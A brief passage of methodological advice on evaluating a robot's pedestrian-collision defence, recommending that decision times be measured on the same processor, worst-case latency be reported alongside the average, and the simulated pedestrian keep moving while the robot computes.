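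Researchers should measure decision times on the same processor and report the slowest decisions as well as the average. The simulator should also keep the pedestrian walking while the robot computes, so that the collision count includes collisions caused by a slow defence.
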